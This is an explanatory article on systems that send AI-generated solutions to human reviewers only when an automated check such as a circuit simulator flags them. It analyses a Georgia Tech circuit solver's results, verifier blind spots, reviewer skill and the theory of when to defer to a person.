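# Human correction of AI-generated solutions that fail automated checks

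## How a failed answer reaches a person

Some AI systems solve a problem, run a software test on the answer, and send the case to a person only when the answer fails. The person then corrects either the system's interpretation of the question or the reasoning built on it. Engineers have built such designs for circuit homework, financial reports and other work where a wrong answer matters and experts are short of time. Cho and Sun (2026) explain in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that having experts review every output still takes their time on every task, while reviewing nothing lets substandard answers through. Sending only the failures to a person is a compromise that works to the extent that the test catches the wrong answers and the person can repair them.

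### The loop

This section uses one invented example. A diagram shows a 9-volt battery in a ring with two resistors, of 1,000 and 2,000 ohms. The battery's positive terminal is at the top, so it drives current clockwise, the same direction as an arrow marked *i*. The question asks for *i*, which is the voltage divided by the total resistance, or 9 / 3,000 amps (3 milliamps). Suppose the model reads the battery upside down.

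1. **Reading.** The model turns the diagram into a written description of the parts, their connections and the direction of the battery. It puts the positive terminal at the bottom.
2. **Solving.** Working from that description, the model arrives at −3 milliamps. The algebra is flawless, since a reversed battery would indeed drive the current against the arrow.
3. **Automated check.** A circuit simulator, a program that computes currents from a text listing of the parts, tests the answer. The model writes the listing after a fresh look at the diagram, and this time it gets the battery right. The simulator returns +3 milliamps, the two numbers differ, and the answer fails.
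4. **Retry.** The software runs the model again in case the error was a one-off. The model starts from the same faulty description and gets −3 again.
5. **Escalation.** After a set number of failures the software passes the case to a reviewer, along with the diagram, the description, the solution and the simulator's result.

The check can be a simulator, a comparison of repeated runs, a proof checker, or a second model that scores the answer. In the version Cho and Sun analyse, a verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The software releases the first answer that clears a threshold, and hands the task to an expert if none does within a fixed number of rounds.

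Cho and Sun prove that extra retries can never lower the share of answers released, but may raise or lower the error rate among those answers. In the battery example, the error rate could rise if each retry also rewrites the simulator's listing, because the model may eventually reverse the battery there too. The two results would then match at −3, and the software would release a wrong answer that it had previously stopped.

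### Two kinds of correction

The reviewer compares the description with the diagram and sees that the description has the battery reversed. The reviewer changes "positive terminal at the bottom" to "at the top" and runs the model again, without needing to comment on the solution itself.

A different mistake calls for feedback on the reasoning. Suppose the model had described the circuit correctly but combined the resistors as if they were in parallel, which gives 13.5 milliamps. The reviewer would point to the fix by writing something like "the resistors are in series, so add them", and the model would have to carry it out in a new attempt.

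Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, use both kinds in a circuit solver built at Georgia Tech. Unrelated fields have similar arrangements. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a tool for animating sketches. After each AI stage, the user can accept the proposal, repair it by hand or have the AI regenerate it. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a system that turns curriculum chapters into structured tables. When its automatic repairs fail, the software writes an escalation report and a person replies in plain text. The software passes that reply to the first attempt of the next run, then continues the loop without the person.

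The idea of correcting a model's intermediate reading predates today's chatbots. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) presented image classifiers that first predict features a person can understand, then predict the final label from those features alone. A radiologist who disagreed with a feature could change it and see the prediction change. Supplying the true features usually improved accuracy, but it slightly increased the error in one variant trained with heavy weight on the final label. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption in much the same way. Adding one relevant phrase to the caption, without changing the classifier, raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the system confused most. Those phrases were drawn from the known correct class, so a reviewer who didn't know the answer would probably achieve a smaller gain.

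### Why a misreading spoils what follows

If the battery is reversed, the answer is wrong even though every later step is valid, so a reviewer who checks only the algebra won't find the error.

Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, trace this cascade through physics and geometry problems. A model misidentifies something in the diagram, so it gets the physics wrong and then calculates the wrong quantity. They also replaced the picture with a description written by a person, which is close to what a reviewer does when correcting a reading. The strongest of their five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed from the image, while the other four solved between 7% and 19% of theirs. In geometry, the models solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had failed, and Gemini had no special advantage. These models are old now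 and the percentages will have changed, but a model that cannot do the physics will still fail after its reading is corrected.

Newer models still misread hard circuits. *SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) tested seven models on 66 schematics from open-source analog chips. The best model, Claude Fable 5, transcribed 56.1% of them exactly. Most failures were wiring errors, and models that recovered the connections also read the component sizes almost perfectly.

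In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 was exactly right more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (51.5% against 42.4%), but its failures tended to be severe, while Sol's were near misses that a person could repair. If a person will review the answers, the model with the lower score may be the better choice.

### The vocabulary, on the same example

The terms below require an example with a batch of problems as well as one with a single problem. In the batch example, a model attempts 100 small circuits and, after all retries, gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The check flags 15 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones, and the reviewer repairs 12 of the 15 flagged wrong answers.

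| Term | Meaning | On the two-resistor circuit | In the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of wrong answers that the check flags | The simulator's +3 exposes the model's −3 | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Missed error | A wrong answer that passes the check | −3 goes out as correct | 5 |
| False alarm | A right answer that the check flags | The model has +3, but a slip in the simulator's listing gives −3 | 4 |
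| Coverage | Share of outputs accepted without a person | The answer goes straight out | 81 of 100 |
| Repair rate | Share of escalated wrong answers that end up right | The reviewer turns the battery round and the model gets +3 | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Shared error | One mistake that feeds both the answer and the check | Both use the reversed battery, and both give −3 | Some or all of the 5 missed errors |

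If the reviewer leaves the four false alarms unchanged, 92 answers end up right. Of the eight that are still wrong, a person reviewed three and nobody looked at the other five.

The term "coverage" comes from research on selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that the system answers, and notes that a more selective system gives fewer answers but can make fewer errors among them. No single figure describes a check well, because a check that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate but zero coverage. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the equivalent point about testing people who correct AI-assisted work, where scoring only the errors they catch "rewards suspicion".

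*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) observes that in a loop that retries until an answer passes, rejecting a right answer wastes time, while a missed error stays in the output. The paper also warns against measuring detection on mistakes made up for convenience, because a check may be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching the ones its solver tends to make.

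In the extreme case, the checker shares the model's error. This would happen in the example if the simulator's listing came from the model's first description instead of a fresh look at the diagram. The simulator would correctly compute the current for a reversed battery, get −3, and the answer would pass. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains why by separating the claim somebody wants checked from the artefact the software runs. A passing check certifies only the artefact, which may not match the claim.

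Two sources of judgment fail together more often the more their errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors overlap completely, this happens 5% of the time, or ten times as often.

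Using a different model as the checker made little difference in tests on 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of joint false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. One possible reason is that different models often fail from the same cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests visual reasoning, attributes 53% of failures to perception and finds that on tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause.

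### What a reviewer must be able to do

Chen and colleagues argue that once the remaining problems reach human attention, "a competent human assistant" can correct them. This depends heavily on the reviewer's competence, as the battery example shows. The reviewer must be able to solve the problem, or they can't tell whether +3 or −3 is correct. They must also recognise the wrong step, which here is in the description, not the solution, and state the fix in a form the model can use. If told only that "the sign is wrong", the model might just delete the minus sign, leaving the battery upside down for the next part of the question.

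*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, argues that reviewers need only verify an output, which is generally easier than producing it. For example, a developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm can still confirm that one works. This argument is fair for accepting or rejecting an answer but weaker for correcting one, since someone who rejects an answer of −3 still has to say what should change. Reviewers also see a biased sample, because the software has already cleared the answers that were easy to verify.

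There is some evidence that subject knowledge helps people notice AI errors. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) reports from earlier research that students often recognise AI errors in simple calculations or familiar material, but often adopt them uncritically in harder settings. People who notice an error may still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessing teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's judgments, and objected to 10% of its correct ones. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often in cases without planted errors (17%) as in cases with them (21%). Revising a rating differs from writing a correction, so this result applies only loosely to people correcting failed answers.

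Overseers also need the means to apply their skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the relevant information, a fair chance of noticing and interpreting it, and the authority and resources to intervene. Even an expert electrical engineer cannot find the reversed battery if they receive the model's solution without the diagram.

### Neighbouring designs, and two kinds of over-reliance

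If a person reviewed every output, they would also see the five errors that the check missed and might catch some of them, but they would have to read 81 more answers than in this loop.

Correcting a failed answer also differs from rating outputs to train a model. Raters score or compare outputs, and developers use the scores to adjust the model, which changes its answers to everybody's questions. A reviewer in the loop repairs one answer without changing the model, so the model may well make the same mistake again, such as reversing a battery. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between a radiologist who corrects one patient's report and a designer who watches for a pattern of errors and retrains the system. *Curriculum Brain* describes an intermediate case, in which the software stores reviewers' comments for use in later runs.

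*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines overreliance on AI as accepting an incorrect output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes a reviewer more likely to do this. A designer who treats an escalated case as solved is relying too much on the reviewer.

A designer can easily overestimate a system's reliability by assuming that review always succeeds. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the reliability of a system that either accepts an AI's answer or sends it for review. The calculation depends on how often review succeeds, which an organisation can measure or assume. They label any result that rests on an assumed rate as conditional, and propose reporting the lowest success rate at which the system would still meet its target. In the invented batch, a designer who assumed that the reviewer repairs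 everything would expect 95 right answers and get 92.

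## A complete system tested: circuit problems checked by a simulator

Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech built their circuit solver so that instructors would not have to prepare solutions by hand for the group's AI tutor. The tutor, already in use in an undergraduate circuits course, needed a worked solution to each homework problem before it could comment on a student's attempt. The study of the solver came out in December 2025, and a later revision added hand-drawn diagrams and a second textbook. The study includes counts for each stage, so readers can trace what happened to the wrong answers.

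At the time, a model working alone was a poor source of reference solutions. Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CIRCUIT*, tested language models on 510 questions about analog circuits, and the best of them, GPT-4o, got the final number right 48.04% of the time. Chen's group used a later model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave it 83 problems from their own course. With just the question and the diagram, it solved 66. Of the 17 failures, six involved a voltage or current source that the model read backwards, five the direction of a labelled current, two the wiring, and five the analysis itself. (One problem had two causes.)

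### Two answers from one reading

The software first prompts the model to describe the diagram in words, including the components, their connections and the direction of every labelled current. It then checks the sources again, because reversed sources were the most common cause of failure. An object detector called YOLO finds the ordinary voltage and current sources, and a short program looks for the diamond shapes that mark dependent sources, whose output varies with something else in the circuit. The software gives the model a cropped image of each source, because Gemini 2.5 Pro read sources reliably in isolation but sometimes reversed them when given the whole diagram. If the two readings disagree, the software keeps the one from the crop.

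The model then solves the problem from the question, the description and the diagram. It is instructed to trust the question first and the description second if they conflict, so a mistake in the description overrides the diagram.

The model also converts the description into an input file for ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator, which calculates its own answer. The two calculations are independent, but both depend on the same reading of the diagram. In the invented battery example, the model looked at the diagram again before writing the simulator's input file. Here, it looks again only at the cropped sources.

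The model often gives a formula while the simulator gives a list of numbers, so their answers can't be compared directly. In one problem, a switch opens and a capacitor charges from 5 volts to 10. The model's answer was 10 − 5e^(−12.5t) volts, where t is the time in seconds. The simulator returned the voltage at about a thousand times, starting at 4.999995 volts. A script evaluates the formula at the same times and checks whether the results are close enough to the simulator's.

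If that test fails, the software compares only the last 5% of the points, since some simulations need time to settle. A formula with the wrong starting voltage but the right final one could pass this looser test. Chen and colleagues found no such case in the 66 problems they could simulate, where the comparison identified every match and mismatch correctly.

A few problems ask for the value of a component instead of a voltage or current. For these, the model's answer goes into the simulated circuit, and the software checks whether the simulator reproduces the voltages or currents stated in the question. The other 17 of the 83 problems don't suit the simulator, for example because they have no diagram or ask for an answer in symbols. A person reads those solutions instead.

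### From 66 right answers to 81

When the answers differ, the software reruns the model and the simulator, with the model's randomness setting slightly higher. A person also proofreads the description of each diagram whose first two answers differed. If the person corrects the description, the software tries again with the new version. If the answers still differ, the person reads the full solution and comments on it, and the model makes a final attempt.

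| Stage | Right answers, of 83 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66 | 79.52% |
| With the improved reading | 71 | 85.54% |
| After the automatic rerun | 76 | 91.57% |
| After a person proofreads the description | 77 | 92.77% |
| After a person comments on the solution | 81 | 97.59% |

The paper has 93.98% for the fourth row, but that would be 78 right answers, and the count beside it is 77.

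The people added five correct answers, as did the improved reading and the rerun. Four of the people's five came from commenting on the solution and only one from correcting a description. The proofreader could correct a misreading in only two printed problems, and the model then solved one of them.

Twelve answers were wrong after the improved reading. The simulator flagged 11 of them (92%) and raised two false alarms. Rerunning the model fixed five of the 11 errors without human help.

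The gain from the improved reading is less certain than it appears in the table, because it compares two separate runs of a model whose score varies. In the first test, the model alone got 17 of the 83 problems wrong. In another test, on only the 66 that suit the simulator, it got 20 wrong. These runs differed by at least three problems, which is large compared with a gain of five. The later gains are less affected by this variation, because each stage starts from the previous stage's answers.

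### How much work was left for people

Chen and colleagues count 12 diagrams and 22 solutions that needed human attention. The 22 solutions include five whose answers were still mismatched after three attempts and 17 for problems that the simulator couldn't handle. The model had solved all 17 of those problems correctly, so most of the 22 solutions needed no correction.

They estimate that proofreading a diagram takes about 2 minutes and commenting on a solution takes 3. Solving an average problem by hand takes 10 minutes, or 15 or more if it is typed up for students. At those rates, the 83 problems would take about 90 minutes of human time, compared with 14 to 21 hours from scratch. But these figures come from the group's experience, not a timing study, and they assume an expert who already knows the task. They also exclude time spent preparing the questions and prompts.

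Whether this is less than 20% of the work depends on how it is measured. It is 7% to 11% of the estimated time. The 12 diagrams are 14.5% of the problems, although the paper reports 15.66%, which would be 13 diagrams and agrees with the 13 first-round mismatches in its results table. The 22 solutions are 26.51% of the problems, which is above 20%. The five problems that needed comments had also needed proofreading, so a person handled 29 or 30 different problems, just over a third of the set. Coverage was therefore about 65%.

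The estimate in minutes is probably the most useful of these to an instructor, but also the least well measured. If reviewing a solution took 10 minutes instead of 3, the total would rise to about four hours. That would still be much less time than writing everything by hand, so the case for the design doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

### One error missed, another not repaired

Two of the 83 problems were still wrong at the end. The textbook numbers them P 8.4-1 and P 10.6-4.

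In P 8.4-1, the model got the wiring wrong when it described the diagram. The simulator worked from the same description, so the error was shared and the answers matched. Nobody looked at the result, because the software only flags a problem for proofreading when the answers differ. A proofreader could well have spotted the mistake in the estimated two minutes.

Problem P 10.6-4 did reach a person. It asks for three currents in an AC circuit, which requires solving three simultaneous equations with complex numbers. The proofreader found nothing wrong with the description, but the model's answers kept failing to match the simulator's. A person then commented on the solution, and the model still got it wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the mathematics. Other experiments have found models that fail to act on correct feedback, but here the trouble seems to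 have been the calculation.

Numerical software solves equations like these almost instantly, so a reviewer with the right equations could have supplied the currents directly. The failure is partly due to the system's design, in which the person explains the mistake and the model must redo the solution. This is an indirect way to get three numbers, though it makes sense if the goal is a full written solution in the model's format.

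The two failures need different remedies. Nobody saw P 8.4-1, so a better reviewer could not have helped, and the problem is no evidence against the claim that a competent assistant can correct whatever reaches human attention. P 10.6-4 did reach a reviewer, so a more sensitive check would not have helped. It is the one clear exception to the claim among the five printed problems that received comments.

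### Hand-drawn diagrams and a second textbook

The revised study repeats the 66 problems that suit the simulator, using four sets of hand-drawn diagrams. Different members of the group drew them on white paper, on lined paper, in a digital notebook, and on white paper with international (IEC) symbols instead of American ones. It also adds 43 problems on similar topics from another textbook with a different drawing style, which for instance puts current arrows inside the wires and uses more colours.

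In the table below, "wrong after comments" means that a person had commented on the solution and the final answer was still wrong.

| Diagrams | Problems | Right, model alone | Diagrams read correctly | Right at the end | Wrong after comments | Wrong without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, first textbook | 66 | 46 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| White paper | 66 | 47 | 56 | 60 | 1 | 5 |
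| Lined paper | 66 | 41 | 53 | 59 | 2 | 5 |
| Digital notebook | 66 | 40 | 58 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| IEC symbols | 66 | 45 | 57 | 61 | 2 | 3 |
| Printed, second textbook | 43 | 25 | 31 | 36 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **373** | **244** | **319** | **340** | **6** | **27** |

The full loop beat the model alone on every set. Final accuracy on the hand-drawn diagrams was between 89% and 92%, and all six improvements are unlikely to be due to chance (the largest p-value is 0.00443). However, the loop ended with a wrong answer in nine cases where the model alone had been right. The first five sets are the same 66 problems drawn in different ways, so they show that the method copes with messy drawings but give little evidence of how it copes with new problems.

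The detector performed worse on messy drawings. It missed 27 of the 75 voltage sources in the set with IEC symbols, where the symbol for a DC voltage source looks much like the one for ground. It also missed 12 of the 34 current sources on lined paper and 12 in the digital notebook. These misses affected the answers less than might be expected, because the model had usually read those sources correctly to begin with.

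The second textbook is the fairer test because Chen and colleagues designed their fixes after studying the model's failures on the original 83 problems, and they fitted some prompts to that set. One prompt, for example, rules out three-terminal switches because none of those problems has one. They also edited four of the original questions in advance, three to specify where a labelled current flows and one to explain what a switch does. These edits are also human corrections, but they were made before the loop started and are not counted in its workload.

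On the second textbook, final accuracy fell to 83.72%, from 96.97% on the printed diagrams of the first. The model misread 12 of the 43 diagrams. Its first attempts produced 16 wrong answers, and the published counts imply that the simulator flagged between nine and 11 of them. It can't have flagged more than 11, because only 11 problems were rerun, and it must have flagged at least nine, because the number of right answers later rose by nine. The detection rate was therefore between 56% and 69%, well below the 92% on the original problems.

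This is a serious drop for anyone who wants to use such a system on their own material. A check that works on the problems its designers studied may be much weaker on a book with different artwork, and the instructor could not tell from the output. Seven wrong solutions in 43 would go to students after passing the simulator's check.

### Where the 33 wrong answers went

The loop ended with 33 wrong answers in 373 runs. With the first textbook's diagrams, printed and hand-drawn, 47 problems reached the stage where a person comments on the solution, and six of them stayed wrong. Six problems from the second textbook reached that stage, and all were solved correctly. So 27 of the 33 wrong answers had received no human comments.

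In the second textbook, the extreme case, people repaired every answer the software flagged, but 7 of 43 answers were still wrong. If people had repaired every flagged answer in all six sets, the total would have risen from 340 right answers to 346, or from 91.2% to 92.8%. Better detection could have improved this system's results much more than better repair.

In some of the 27 cases, the answers may have differed at first and then agreed on a wrong result after a rerun or a corrected description. The published counts don't separate these cases from the errors that passed the check immediately. In all 27, the software accepted a wrong answer that no person had commented on.

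Chen and colleagues attribute 19 of the 33 remaining errors, including all seven in the second textbook, to misread diagrams, which led the model and the simulator to the same wrong answer. Another two came from misread graphs, and the other 12 were mistakes in understanding or solving a circuit that the model had read correctly.

Some of those 12 must also have passed the check. If none of the 19 shared misreadings reached the commenting stage, then eight other errors didn't reach it either, and at most two of those can be misread graphs. That leaves at least six cases in which the model read the circuit correctly, made an error later, and still matched the simulator. A likely explanation is that the model misunderstood the circuit in the same way when it wrote the simulator's input file. If so, describing the diagram correctly doesn't guarantee that the two answers are independent.

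An earlier version of the paper concluded that reasoning was the main obstacle, because comments on the solution had added four right answers and proofreading only one. The revision, with more data, finds that most of the remaining errors are misreadings. Both findings can be true, because the simulator catches many reasoning errors but misses shared misreadings. A reviewer who judged the system by the cases sent for comment would think the model reads well but reasons badly.

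Models of that generation probably were better at reading circuit diagrams than at reasoning about them. *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 8,006 circuit problems. Commercial models scored above 85% on reading tasks, such as identifying components and their connections, but below 19% on deriving equations and other analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the eight, which is one reason Chen's group gives for choosing it. It made no mistakes on the tests of components and connections, yet it misread 12 of 43 textbook diagrams, although the second test was stricter and counted any small inconsistency in the description as a failure.

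### How much the people added

In the five sets based on the first textbook, 17 answers were right after proofreading and 41 after comments. Chen and colleagues describe these as additional problems solved, an average of 3.4 and 8.2 per set. They can't all be additional, because on white paper the four attempts produced 50, 11, 3 and 11 right answers, a total of 75 in a set of 66 problems.

The surplus arises because a false alarm makes the loop retry an answer that was already right. In the digital notebook set, four problems went to a third attempt. The model solved three of them correctly, but the simulator got all four wrong, so those three went on to a person even though the model's answers were correct. They were then counted again among the ten out of ten that were right after comments.

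Across the five sets, the model's right answers rose from 257 after its first attempt to 304 at the end. The rerun, the proofreading and the comments together therefore produced a net gain of 47, although the two human steps alone supposedly account for 58. At least 11 of those 58 must have been repeats or made up for right answers that later went wrong. The rerun presumably produced some of the 47, so the human share must be lower still, though the published counts don't show by how much.

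The same issue affects the repair rate. Across both textbooks, 47 of the 53 problems that received comments (89%) ended up right, but some of the 53 were right beforehand, so the true rate is probably a little lower. The count for the original 83 problems is unaffected, since it rises from 66 right answers to 81 without counting any problem twice.

Because of false alarms, the reviewer also has to decide whether to believe the simulator's answer or the model's. In these five sets, the simulator's final answer was right in 281 of 330 cases, fewer than the model's 304. A reviewer who treated the simulator as the answer key would sometimes replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

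### What the comparison leaves out

Chen and colleagues compare the full loop with a single attempt by the model alone. Excluding human time, the loop takes about five and a half minutes and costs 46 cents per problem, while a single attempt takes a minute and a half and costs 12 cents. For the same money as the loop, the model could make nearly four separate attempts and the software could take the most common answer, but the study doesn't compare the loop with this approach.

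The paper also does not test an extra attempt without human help at the stages where people stepped in. Some of the problems solved right after a comment might have been solved without it. Rerunning the model unaided gave a right answer in 39 of 80 cases across the five sets. The problems that reached a person later were probably harder, so unaided reruns would likely have solved a smaller share of them, but it is very unlikely that they would have solved none. One could measure the effect of the comments by giving a comment to half of all the problems with persistent mismatches, giving the other half only another attempt, and comparing the success rates.

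The study also doesn't show how well an ordinary teaching assistant would do. Its time estimates come from an expert with a solid background in circuits who knew the procedure. Someone less familiar with the procedure would probably take longer and might accept a wrong description or send the model a misleading comment.

A correct final answer can hide faulty steps, as the researchers note, citing their own work on grading student homework (EDU-CIRCUIT-HW), and a worked solution with faulty steps is of little use to a student. So they also checked the reasoning by hand, and found no answer that was right by accident. An instructor who wanted the same assurance would have to read every solution, which would cancel much of the saving.

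### Catching a misreading before both answers depend on it

Chen and colleagues propose dealing with shared misreadings by redrawing the circuit. A language model would convert the description into a netlist, the text format that simulators use, and the drawing package CircuiTikZ would turn the netlist into a new diagram. A person could compare this diagram with the original and, if they differed, edit the netlist or describe the problem in plain words.

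This could catch an error like the one in P 8.4-1, if somebody compared the pictures even when the two answers matched. At the estimated two minutes each, checking all 83 problems would take up to 2 hours and 46 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for all the human work in the present design. Comparing two drawings may well be quicker than checking a written description against a drawing. The system would save less time but still a lot, which seems worthwhile if most of the remaining errors are misreadings.

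The new drawing would have to be accurate, or the person would waste time on mistakes that the drawing program introduced. *Weave* (2026) describes software that draws a schematic from a netlist by fixed rules, converts the schematic back into a netlist, and compares every connection with the input netlist. This guarantees that the drawing matches the netlist, but the person still has to judge whether the netlist matches the original diagram.

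Another option is to read the diagram twice, using different methods. *SINA* (2026) describes a converter in which a YOLO detector and GPT-4o each identify the components, and the software compares their lists. An error by one shows up as a disagreement, whereas Chen's solver would carry it into both answers. However, the comparison covers only the components, and the error in P 8.4-1 was in the wiring.

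A model can also do the proofreading. In *AutoVSR* (2026), the model receives the original schematic, the generated netlist and an error message, and has to fix the netlist. The prompt covers mismatched connections, but most of the errors it lists are electrical faults such as a missing ground. A reversed battery is not a fault of this kind, so an automatic test for such faults would not flag it.

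### Newer models on circuit problems

The accuracy figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is now dated. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,000 problems from 27 university textbooks and problem collections. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 84.8%, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6, came within a percentage point of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3%. All the models worked without a simulator or human help. Their scores aren't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.52% because the problems are different.

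The results look better still in a smaller test. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro got a perfect score on electromagnetism problems that can't be solved without the diagram. One of these problems was a circuit, on which ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made small wiring mistakes.

Every model that Yang and colleagues tested still did worse on problems with a long chain of dependent steps than on routine problems with several steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8 points lower on the long-chain problems. Typical mistakes include giving an intermediate current of 1 amp when the correct answer is the 3 amps in a shared branch, and leaving out a factor of one half, which turns 12.5 watts into 25. A simulator could expose both mistakes if its input file specified the right quantity. The study scored only final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the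 remaining errors a check like Chen's would catch.

Other designs give the simulator a larger role and leave the person out. *SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has several copies of a model write simulation programs, run them in ngspice and derive the answer from the results. The system reaches 83% accuracy. In the main tests, however, it receives a correct netlist along with the diagram, so it skips the step that caused most of the final errors at Georgia Tech. It also has no second answer to compare with the first. The software repairs a program that fails to run, but a program that runs and simulates the wrong thing is still used for the final answer.

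## The theory of which cases to send to a person

The Georgia Tech solver sends a person every problem whose two answers still differ, regardless of how long the review will take or how likely it is to fail. A more efficient rule would weigh the effort of a review against the harm it is likely to prevent. Engineers have studied such rules since the 1950s, first for pattern-recognition machines and later for systems that share work with people.

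### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, and *q* the chance that the answer is right after a review. A review costs *c*, and a wrong answer that goes out costs *L*. Releasing the answer then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Escalating it costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, because reviewers sometimes fail too. Escalation is cheaper when

*q* − *p* > *c* / *L*

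A case should go to a reviewer only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the time a review takes divided by the time an error wastes. If a review takes 3 minutes and a wrong solution wastes 30 minutes of people's time, the ratio is 0.1, so a reviewer who gets 95% of such cases right should see an answer only if the model's chance of being right is below 85%.

The cost of a review and the cost of an error need a common unit. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, calculates the cost of a review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate and can depend on the type of error. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their illustrative scenario,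 missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews, and a false warning costs as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, the rule sends a "safe" prediction to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "warm" prediction only if that chance is above 33%.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The oldest version of the rule gives a machine a "reject option", which lets it decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the machine should decline when the expected loss from answering is greater than a fixed loss from rejecting. This is the rule above with *q* = 1, as if whoever received the rejected case always got it right. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the loss is 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error. The machine therefore answers only when it is more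 than 80% sure, and its decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

Chow also worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, so the first rejections remove the most errors per case.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best policy is to answer when the risk is below some threshold, whether one fixes the penalty for rejecting, the highest acceptable error rate, or the lowest acceptable coverage. An instructor who doesn't know how much harm a wrong solution does can therefore set the threshold by how many solutions there is time to review.

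People are better at some cases than others, which a fixed penalty for rejecting a case doesn't reflect. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the penalty with the expected loss of the particular person who will decide, and called this approach "learning to defer". In their example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Under the reject option, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues also prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

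*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the most accurate policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Adding a penalty for consulting the expert gives the rule derived above.

They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. A simple model trained on every case may waste its limited capacity on cases the expert would have handled, whereas joint training lets it specialise in the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model will do badly if the experts are unavailable, because it then has to answer the cases that its training left to them. This is a good reason to train the model and the rule separately where staffing varies. A designer who buys access to a model such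 as Gemini usually can't retrain it, and has to fit the rule to the model as it is.

### What the system must estimate

The rule needs the model's probabilities to be accurate, so that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. Ranking the answers from most to least doubtful isn't enough. Yu and colleagues combined six groups of warning signs into a score that ranked the river model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Yet decisions based on the combined score cost 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to plain confidence. The combined score had to be accurate near the 1% threshold, and there were few errors to learn from. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule is not the best available when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each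 type of case.

For the reviewer, *q* measures more than expertise, because the outcome also depends on whether the model acts on the correction and whether the answer was wrong to begin with. If *h* is the repair rate and *b* is the chance that a review spoils a right answer, then *q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*h*, and the condition for escalating becomes

(1 − *p*)*h* − *pb* > *c* / *L*

If reviewers repair 90% of wrong answers and spoil no right ones, and the cost ratio is 0.1, the software should escalate answers with less than an 89% chance of being right. If reviewers spoil 5% of right answers, the threshold drops to 84%.

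For a whole group of cases, Yu and colleagues put the break-even point at the model's own accuracy, so review improves the results only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In one of their tests the predicted break-even point was 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to whether review will help, especially since escalated cases tend to be hard for people too.

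Past records are misleading too, because nobody learns whether a released answer was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few lucky results can make one confidence level look reliable, so the software stops escalating answers at that level, receives no further evidence about them, and never corrects its estimate. The paper's algorithm prevents this by treating each level as unreliable until people have reviewed enough of its answers. A simpler remedy is to have a person review a random sample of the answers that passed. This also yields an estimate of the detection rate, which escalated cases alone can't provide.

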